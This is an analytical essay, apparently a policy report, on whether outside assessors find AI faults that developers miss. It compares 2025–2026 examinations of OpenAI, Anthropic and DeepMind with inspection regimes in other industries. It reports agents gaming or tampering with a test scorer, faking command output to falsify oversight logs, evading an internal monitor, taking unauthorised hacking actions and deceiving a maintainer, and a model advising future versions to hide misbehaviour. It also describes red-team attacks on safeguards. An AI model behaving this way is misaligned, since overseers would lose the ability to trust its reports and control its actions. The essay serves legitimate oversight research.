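In July and August 2026, while OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, two outside researchers examined the system it uses to monitor its own agents. One was from METR and the other from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity the system covered and whether an agent could evade it.

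If developers' own work made outside analysis redundant, the two researchers should have found nothing that OpenAI didn't already know. The same test can be used on the other outside examinations of 2025 and 2026, but it is hard to apply strictly because a company that hears about a fault has a reason to say it was already working on the problem.

### Inside OpenAI's monitoring system

The two researchers worked at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. They could read internal code and documentation and question some of the technical staff, which is far more access than most outside testers get. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their recent actions from the monitor. Two settings could have switched off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI's coding agents could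 also, in principle, have bypassed their safety restrictions and done anything the person running them could do.

The researchers estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of the traffic from OpenAI's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, so the monitor could not check the remaining 6 to 25 percent or so. OpenAI was expanding the system at the time, and the eligible share has probably risen since.

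This is the clearest published case of outsiders detecting something a developer had missed. OpenAI had written the code, employed the people who understood it, and was already investigating what its unmonitored agents had done. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses. CNA notes in a longer report that METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

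The public knows much less than OpenAI does about what METR and Redwood found. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and let the company remove sensitive information. It is unclear from the press reports whether they found the same monitoring weaknesses that OpenAI disclosed in early October, before the summary appeared.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

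METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack itself. According to the opening of METR's report, which beSpacific reposted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did, including their raw reasoning traces.

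In July, OpenAI reported that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their test, according to The Decoder. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes traces that pointed to a different main motive. The agents found a general way of producing the answers in less than four hours, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The reason they gave most often for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

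An engineer trying to prevent another attack would want to know this, because hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the agents' main reason for attacking. Hugging Face's own records could show what the agents took but not why, and even reasoning traces are an imperfect guide to that.

The investigators also found that some agents had worked out how to appear to run one command while running another, which left false output in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. The fakes that the investigators noticed were crude trials that would fool nobody, but agents may be able to falsify the logs that people plan to use to oversee them.

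Three people couldn't read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so AI agents did much of the reading. Most of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out roughly 5 percent of the activity under investigation. In one case, the agent analysing a transcript failed to make clear that another agent had submitted malicious code with a misleading label. A second analysing agent, reviewing the first one's work, suggested that the first might have exaggerated how bad the behaviour was. METR found no evidence that either analysing agent had done this on purpose. But an investigator who relies on the developer's own models may miss the same things those models miss, and in the example of the two imperfect checkers, shared misses make the second checker useless.

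OpenAI had restricted access to the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't run it to test what would have made it behave differently. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded its safeguards and planned fixes. It's hard to say how many of their findings were new to OpenAI, which drew on their work for its own report.

### What government testers found

In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, for instance to fill in web forms. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI used access before the release to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released version.

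CAISI's staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

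OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to find this fault, because the victims would have been its own customers, but its testing missed it. The quick repair fits the argument for redundancy, but that argument also depends on a public body using the same methods as the developer, or worse ones. A company with a strong incentive to find faults may still not think of every way to look for them. CAISI succeeded by combining conventional computer security with expertise in AI agents, and OpenAI credits it with finding a new way to combine the two.

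The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 until at least August, it tried to get past the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some restrictions removed, and the reasoning traces of the models that monitor users. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforces its rules, and how it trains its classifiers, the smaller systems that screen for dangerous material.

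AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its testers benefited from tools and details that the public doesn't have. OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder for real attackers to reach without this access, so the number of reports probably overstates the immediate danger.

Both government bodies also tested Anthropic's classifiers, before and after deployment, and found several ways past them. One attack led Anthropic to redesign the safeguards instead of just blocking that attack, according to the company's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic had let the testers see its classifiers' scores for each attempt, which helped them improve their attacks.

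Most public information about these three examinations comes from the developers, who had a reason to make the partnerships look productive but also a reason not to exaggerate the number of weaknesses in their products.

### The UK Institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI made an unexpected finding while comparing how well seven models could attack two simulated computer networks across 122 runs. To measure the models' full abilities, the testers had given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

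On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of the test machines. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert and then reviewed the transcripts. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

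Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). These rates aren't reliable estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and a mistake in the instructions for some runs led the agent to think it couldn't finish the task by permitted means.

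Judging from these figures, a competent developer could miss such a fault by chance. If a model misbehaves in 3 percent of runs, a developer that runs the test 20 times has about a 54 percent chance of never seeing it happen (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). More testing by anyone, including the developer, would help.

OpenAI and Anthropic already knew that their models could break into real systems, because both had disclosed cases in the previous two weeks. AISI's main new finding was an attempt to deceive real people, which AISI had never observed before. Anthropic said it looked forward to learning more from AISI while it did its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That suggests the findings were at least partly new to the company. Neither developer had announced a fix at that point.

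The public body had also made some of the same mistakes as OpenAI. It hadn't reconsidered whether internet access was still safe for more capable models, and it had no monitor designed to watch the tests as they ran. Axios reports a similar failure at Irregular, a private company that tests models for OpenAI. The models there received internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that had the same name as a fictional company in the test. Each outside organisation that runs capable agents with their safeguards off adds to the risk of an accident. A checker that only read the developer's results would not add this risk.

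AISI published its account a week after the alert and disclosed its own errors in it. Although it had no product to protect, it did have a reputation at stake.

### Findings that needed no special access

Some outsiders found problems using little more than public information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., April 2026) examines a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months, working mainly from published documents with only brief contact with DeepMind.

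DeepMind's argument concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. It had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert.
2. In DeepMind's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't show enough of these abilities.

The reviewers challenged the first step with examples of major damage that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In both cases one bad change got past ordinary controls, so a model trusted to make such changes might not need to be very skilled at deception to cause similar damage. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own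 $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out that the model was deliberately doing badly on the tests (sandbagging).

These were faults in the argument, and nobody showed that the model was dangerous. DeepMind had already acknowledged some of the doubts. It wasn't clear whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or published it only as research. DeepMind could comment on a draft of the review, but the reviewers' summary of their findings mentions no change to the safety case.

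In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through their public interfaces, with some of the safety filters relaxed. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's side of the exercise, which used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help to simulated users planning serious crimes, usually after a simple request. Almost every model from either company also showed some sycophancy, in a few cases by encouraging users who seemed delusional.

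OpenAI (2025) responded that the areas for improvement generally matched its own research priorities, so this exercise is weaker evidence that outside analysts find what developers miss. Some of Anthropic's scenarios were unfamiliar to OpenAI, but it apparently already knew about the main faults, which were still present in models it was selling. The exercise may therefore have done more to inform the public, including OpenAI's customers, about these faults than to detect them. OpenAI adds that its next model, GPT-5, was substantially better on misuse and sycophancy.

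### What access to internals adds

Casper and colleagues, who made the first full case for giving auditors deep access, asked for both white-box access to the model and "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, documentation, training data and internal test results. The later examinations mostly support the second request.

| What outsiders examined | Kind of outsider | Where the findings came from | Was public access enough? |
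|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring system | Private | Internal code, documents and staff | No |
| The Hugging Face attack | Private | Transcripts with raw reasoning | No |
| ChatGPT Agent | Public body | Attacks on the product, after early access | Possibly |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards | Public body | Prototypes, less restricted models, monitors' reasoning | For some findings |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Public bodies | Prototypes, internal documents, live scores | For some findings |
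| Seven models' hacking ability | Public body | Transcripts and network alerts, with filters off | Probably not |
| DeepMind's safety case | Private | Published documents | Yes |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Rival developer | Outputs, with some filters relaxed | Mostly |

The outsiders gained most from seeing the systems around the model, such as the code that decides which agents to monitor. A good software auditor could do much of that part of low-level analysis, and it needs no scientific breakthrough. None of the findings described here came from reading a model's activations. The models with fewer restrictions also partly substituted for access to the weights, because testers didn't have to fine-tune a model to stop it refusing.

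Private assessors made both of the discoveries that clearly depended on seeing inside a company's operations. The public bodies made their findings by attacking safeguards and running models. This record is good evidence for outside analysis, but weaker evidence that a government has to do the most intrusive part of it.

The best direct evidence on white-box access is the Anthropic experiment that Amodei described, published as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The researchers trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted the scoring system used in training would rate highly, even when that system was wrong. Four teams then tried to discover this hidden objective. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

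Casper and colleagues would have predicted this result, but four teams are too few to prove it. Even if all four had been equally likely to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that the single failure would be the team with the least access. The successful teams also used the training data as well as interpretability, so we can't tell from this result how much the weights alone would have helped. A better experiment would give some teams only the data and others only the weights, and repeat the search on many models, some with different planted faults and some with none.

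### Is interpretability too immature for oversight?

The AI Frontiers essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers have spent years trying to explain models through their smallest parts, with little practical benefit. It attributes this more to the goal than to the effort, because a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and there may be no explanation of it that is both accurate and short enough for a person to understand. If so, a public body that obtained a model's weights might not be able to do much with them.

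This is a serious objection to any law that would require a full explanation of a model's internals before its release, but less serious for an overseer who only wants to find faults. An auditor who can identify only 3 percent of a model's concepts, roughly the most that Anthropic had managed by Amodei's figures, can't show that the model has no dangerous goal, because the goal could be in the other 97 percent. But one suspicious feature in the 3 percent would be enough to start an investigation, and the auditor could then check it by ordinary testing.

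The essay recommends studying patterns across the whole network instead of individual neurons and circuits. Analysts need the activations for that too, so the essay also isn't an argument against access. Casper and colleagues' classifier for political sycophancy takes this network-wide approach, and it can be useful without explaining how the model works.

An overseer can't avoid the problem by relying on behaviour alone, either. DeepMind claimed that its model lacked certain dangerous abilities, but Barrett and colleagues point out that its tests observed what the model did on particular tasks. They argue, from experience in other safety-critical industries, that black-box tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision. They would add evidence about how the developer builds its systems and runs its company, which would help even if interpretability never matured.

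Immature methods are a problem for developers as well. If nobody can reliably interpret a model's internals, a developer's claim to have done so deserves checking. The greater danger is that a public body would use the same unreliable method, find no problems, and officially endorse the model without good reason.

### The examinations nobody hears about

The published cases show that outsiders sometimes find things developers have missed, but not how often. An assessor that looks for a month and finds nothing new has little to announce, so successful examinations are probably over-represented. Suppose outsiders did 50 examinations and found something new in 10. If they published all 10 of those but only 5 of the other 40, readers would see a success rate of 67 percent when the true rate was 20 percent.

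Other kinds of selection work in the opposite direction, because a developer can keep an embarrassing finding confidential or decline to let anyone look. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic didn't give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although AISI had found most of its unsanctioned actions in the earlier Mythos 5. Any faults AISI found later would come too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. Developers' limits on an investigation can also hide faults. METR and Redwood's August investigation covered one week in July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

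It is therefore unclear whether the published record makes outside analysis look better or worse than it is. A few good cases are still enough to show that outsiders can find things developers missed. But to decide whether a permanent public body would be worth its budget, a government would need to know how many examinations it takes to find one serious fault.

One way to find out would be to choose what to examine before knowing what is there. METR has called on AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder. It has also tried something closer to a survey. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks and documented dozens of incidents.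 METR fixed the period in advance, so no company could pick a favourable month. But all four had agreed to take part, and the results may not hold for developers that haven't allowed outside assessments.

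## What happened in other industries whose firms also had reason to prevent harm?

Governments have inspected factories, aircraft and power stations for decades, so there is far more evidence about outside checks in those industries than in AI. In a few cases, inspectors visited companies chosen at random. If a company's own interest in avoiding accidents made inspection redundant, the inspected companies should have done no better than the rest.

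### Random inspections in California

Employers in California pay when their workers get hurt. Workers' compensation insurance covers medical bills and replaces wages, and an injury can also hold up production. From 1996 to 2006, the state's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, still inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency hadn't picked. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals, which seem to be in logarithms, convert to reductions of about 2 to 16 percent in injuries and 8 to 40 percent in costs, so inspection probably helped, but it's uncertain how much.

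The researchers counted compensation claims instead of the injuries recorded in employers' logs. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. Anyone judging a new overseer of AI would face the same problem, because a developer that began to record its agents' misbehaviour properly would look worse at first.

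Levine (2012) reported in congressional testimony that 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. He found no significant effect on jobs, pay or sales either. But the range for sales was from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise, so the study can't rule out a moderate fall in sales.

The savings are harder to reconcile with the argument that oversight is redundant. These employers' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year, and a 26 percent cut would save about $33,000 over five years. Levine uses an insurer's survey of executives to add indirect costs such as lost production, and estimates that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000. That estimate doesn't subtract what employers spent on fixing hazards, and insurers may have kept much of the saving. Still, many employers seem to have been overlooking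 improvements that would have paid for themselves, even though they already had a reason to look for hazards.

Levine described the study to Congress as a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evidence. In the Department of Labor's review, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, the reviewers disagreed because the researchers didn't know the full list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample and had to choose a matching comparison group themselves. The reviewers rated the evidence "moderate", though they were confident that inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

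The same three researchers later studied a programme of the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that did use a proper lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the work, reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4 percent in the year of the inspection and the next three. A result this large would turn up about 7 percent of the time even if inspections had no effect. Each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries, which is roughly $4,250 per injury prevented.

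*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate for the same programme: each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9 percent reduction. The longer period explains some of the difference. Many workplaces that lost the lottery were also inspected later, so simply comparing them with the workplaces that were selected understates the effect. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most.

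These studies are a fairly hard test of public inspection, because employers bear much more of the loss when a worker is injured than an AI developer does when a criminal uses its model against a stranger. But the California firms had only about 34 employees on average, so an inspector could probably teach them something. Leading AI developers know more about their models than any inspector does, and nobody has a list of hazards in a model's internals comparable to the standard list for a sawmill.

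OSHA and the state agencies can visit less than 1 percent of some 8 million workplaces, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Coverage would be easier in AI, where a public body could examine every leading developer and would only have to choose which models and systems to look at first.

### Auditors who worked for the polluter

Unlike injured workers, who have a claim against their employer, people who live downwind of a factory often have no dealings with it. In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat set up a system that required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. The auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator, but the plants chose and paid them.

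Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, over two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
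- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

Under the old system, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements. To find out, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants still under the old system. These are the results for soot and dust from boiler chimneys:

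| | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, within the legal limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. An auditor who invented a number in that range could pass the plant without making it look suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent.

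Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly when the plant didn't choose and pay it. This suggests the problem lay more in the arrangement than in the auditors. Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes, and they think each depended on the others. For example, a higher fee alone wouldn't stop a plant from secretly paying for a favourable report.

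Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and it fell most at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of the plants in the sample. Accurate readings reduced pollution partly because the regulator could and did punish plants.

However, private auditors took the new measurements, not the regulator's own staff. They did the work much better once someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their readings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against letting companies hire their own auditors than for having civil servants do every audit.

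Catching a dishonest auditor by repeating the work would be harder in AI than in pollution monitoring. Two technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two honest researchers can reach different conclusions about what a model's activations mean. If their pay depended on agreeing, they might leave out the surprising finding that made the audit worthwhile. Simpler AI tests are easier to recheck than chimney readings because a second auditor can run the same test on a saved copy of the same weights, while the colleges in Gujarat could not measure the same smoke as the first auditor.

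### Does a bad reputation do the regulator's work?

Even without a regulator, a polluter might fear losing customers and investors. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tested this with share prices. When news of a violation breaks, the company's market value should fall by about the amount investors expect it to pay in fines, damages and cleanup costs. If investors also expect customers or business partners to leave, the value should fall further. Economists treat that additional fall as the reputational penalty.

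*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to Mirova's summary of the same title. The study measured share prices over the two days around the first press report and had figures for the fines in 148 cases. Market values fell by about as much as the legal penalties, so on average investors didn't seem to expect any significant reputational loss beyond those penalties.

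*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the earlier analysis and also found no significant reputational penalty, either in the original data or in more recent data. Wehrly worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

Companies that deceive the people they do business with lose much more than polluters do. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of accounting fraud, puts the reputational loss at more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. At that ratio, a company that paid $10 million in penalties would lose another $75 million or more as investors, customers and suppliers demanded better terms. A polluter with the same penalty would lose little beyond the $10 million.

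Harming customers can be expensive for a firm. The economists Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in 1985 that shareholders lost more after recalls of drugs and cars than the recalls themselves cost, although later researchers disputed the result for cars. The economics of externalities would predict that firms have less reason to prevent harm to people who aren't their customers, such as most of the people a polluter harms.

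This is a serious problem for the claim that harmful failures always cost developers money. The problem may be smaller for AI, because harm to outsiders can reveal a fault that customers care about too. If a company's agent ignores its instructions and attacks a stranger's server, it might also ignore a customer's instructions. A business choosing an agent would want to know that, even if it didn't care about the stranger.

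The studies could also understate the problem, because they include only violations that somebody discovered and the press reported. A company that pollutes in secret avoids both fines and damage to its reputation. Where legal penalties are the main deterrent, companies also need some idea of what they would pay. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) could explain very little of the variation in penalties, which supports the view that they are unpredictable. This strengthens the case for clear and well-enforced law, though courts could provide some of that without a public body that examines every company.

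### Boeing's own inspectors

Aircraft makers have a very strong commercial reason to prevent accidents, since a crash kills their customers' passengers and is widely reported. They still need a public regulator to approve each new design. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, base their argument for mandatory outside evaluation of AI partly on this example, writing that aviation "rejects manufacturer self-attestation". In practice, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, whom it authorises to act on its behalf.

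The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made the software considerably more powerful, but some of the FAA staff reviewing the plane didn't know how much it had changed. Faulty sensor readings later caused MCAS to repeatedly force down the noses of two planes, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

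Boeing's commercial incentives both encouraged and discouraged caution. It was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model, and its airline customers wanted a plane that their pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. That gave Boeing a reason to play down its new software, MCAS. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. The plane also stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. The prospect of such losses should have made Boeing extremely careful, but it could do so only if the people making the decisions thought a disaster was likely.

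The FAA failed too, partly because it lacked information and partly because a public body, like a company, can hesitate to act on a danger it has found. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed within five months.

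American airlines had an excellent safety record for years under delegation before the 737 MAX, so that disaster doesn't prove that regulators should do all the work themselves. But delegation failed over a late software change, in an industry with detailed standards and long experience of inspection. AI developers change their models all the time and have few settled standards. An overseer that relied on developers' employees would need its own way of learning what had changed since the last test. Otherwise, it could approve a version the developer had already replaced.

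### Nuclear plants that inspect one another

The American nuclear industry is the best-known example of companies policing themselves with some success. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The Institute inspects and grades each plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with the others, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. Many people in and outside the industry credit the Institute with much of the improvement in safety since then.

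The nuclear power companies had a strong reason to look for one another's faults, because another serious accident anywhere might have led the government to close every plant. Most of them also had regional monopolies, so a company could teach a neighbouring one how to run its reactor more safely without losing customers.

The Institute is backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, keeps its own inspectors at each one and can shut a plant down. That power mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the Institute had criticised for years without its managers fixing the problems. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. While the plant was closed, the Institute put more pressure on the company that ran it, and the company's top executives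 soon left.

At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, the industry's own inspectors had noticed much of what was wrong, so public oversight helped more by adding pressure to act than by finding problems. It also gives the public more information about plants, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations keeps its plant evaluations confidential. It is hard to say how well the Institute would have done without the Commission, because the two have always operated alongside each other.

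AI developers also have something to fear from one another's accidents, but in other ways they are badly placed to copy the Institute. They compete for the same customers, so they have reason to keep rivals away from their models' internals, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. Reactors also change slowly, so an experienced operator visiting another plant knows what good practice looks like, but nobody has 20 years' experience of running an advanced AI model.

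### Which industries use public auditors?

Governments have already had to decide in many industries whether to audit companies themselves. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one from the European Union. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, online platforms, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

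Public involvement in audits ranges from aircraft, where public bodies help to develop the audits, collect the evidence and judge it, to radio devices, where private auditors collect and judge the evidence and the government checks the auditors. Public bodies tended to be more involved in industries with the features below.

| Feature that went with public auditing | Stein and colleagues' view of advanced AI |
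|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | High |
| Possible harm to outsiders | Disputed, from fairly low to catastrophic |
| Cost of verifying a company's claims | High for deep tests, lower for standard ones |
| Sensitivity of the information | High for deep tests, lower for black-box ones |
| A few large companies | Yes |

The last feature matters because a public body has fewer audits to do when a few large companies dominate an industry, so its slower pace is less of a problem. Thousands of companies make radio devices, by contrast, and a public body could hardly test every product itself.

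From this pattern, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in white-box and grey-box tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security. Private auditors could do most of the rest under public oversight, including black-box tests and audits of how a developer manages risk and protects its computers. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this. The reverse happened in 2026, when private assessors from METR and Redwood Research got the deepest look inside OpenAI.

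The inference is reasonable, but the nine cases can't show that public auditing works better. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they studied who does the audits, not how effective the audits are. They also used rough measures, judging public concern about an industry by the number of news search results and the rarity of auditors' skills by salaries. Governments may have taken over aircraft audits because crashes frighten voters, whether or not officials are better at preventing them.

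Aviation also ranks among the most publicly audited industries in the comparison, although Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's checking on the 737 MAX. A public body can be formally responsible for every step and still depend on what the company tells it. Stein and colleagues' proposal to make up for the government's lack of expertise carries the same risk, because it would form joint teams of officials, publicly appointed experts and senior staff from the AI developer. The developer's staff could help explain how the model works, but the officials would need enough skill and access to notice when an explanation was wrong.

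They could acquire some of that skill by doing audits, as Stein and colleagues recommend, but speed would remain a problem. The FAA took about five years to approve the 737 MAX, while OpenAI replaced a cancelled model in seven weeks. A public body that examined every model as thoroughly as the FAA examines an aircraft would still be working on one when the next three came out. It could keep up more easily with systems that developers reuse across models, such as the monitoring software METR and Redwood examined at OpenAI.

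## Can private assessors do the job instead of a public body?

A private assessor doesn't have to approve a product before it goes on sale, so it may keep up with AI developers more easily than an agency that works like the FAA. Many people therefore take the middle position that developers need outside checks but can get them from private organisations. In the White House Accord, which follows this approach, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord was a sign that there would be no government regulation for now.

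CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) points out that the accord left open who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see and whom they would report to. Developers and assessors have since begun to settle these questions in private contracts.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. Each organisation has its own task, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

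- Apollo Research will test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether the company's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour, and look for gaps in them.
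- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models during training to help find and fix faults.

OpenAI says the access should help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", and it doesn't claim that its own analysis makes their work redundant. A year earlier, it wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments protect against blind spots.

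Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

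If a model could plan subversion without leaving a trace, a clean record in tests and internal use would be weak evidence that it hadn't tried. OpenAI already has some reason to worry. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.

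To check the claims, Apollo will get relevant code and training data, the reasoning traces and rewards from reinforcement learning, and checkpoints that it can query. An outsider with only the finished model couldn't do the same work. A model that lets its operators shut it down in every test may be obedient, or its developer may have trained it to pass that particular test. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, argues that only an assessor who can see the training data and test logs can tell which.

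METR can choose what to investigate in the training run it is studying. It can query checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did in training and tests, and see what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Because METR doesn't have to repeat OpenAI's searches, it should be less likely to miss the faults that OpenAI misses.

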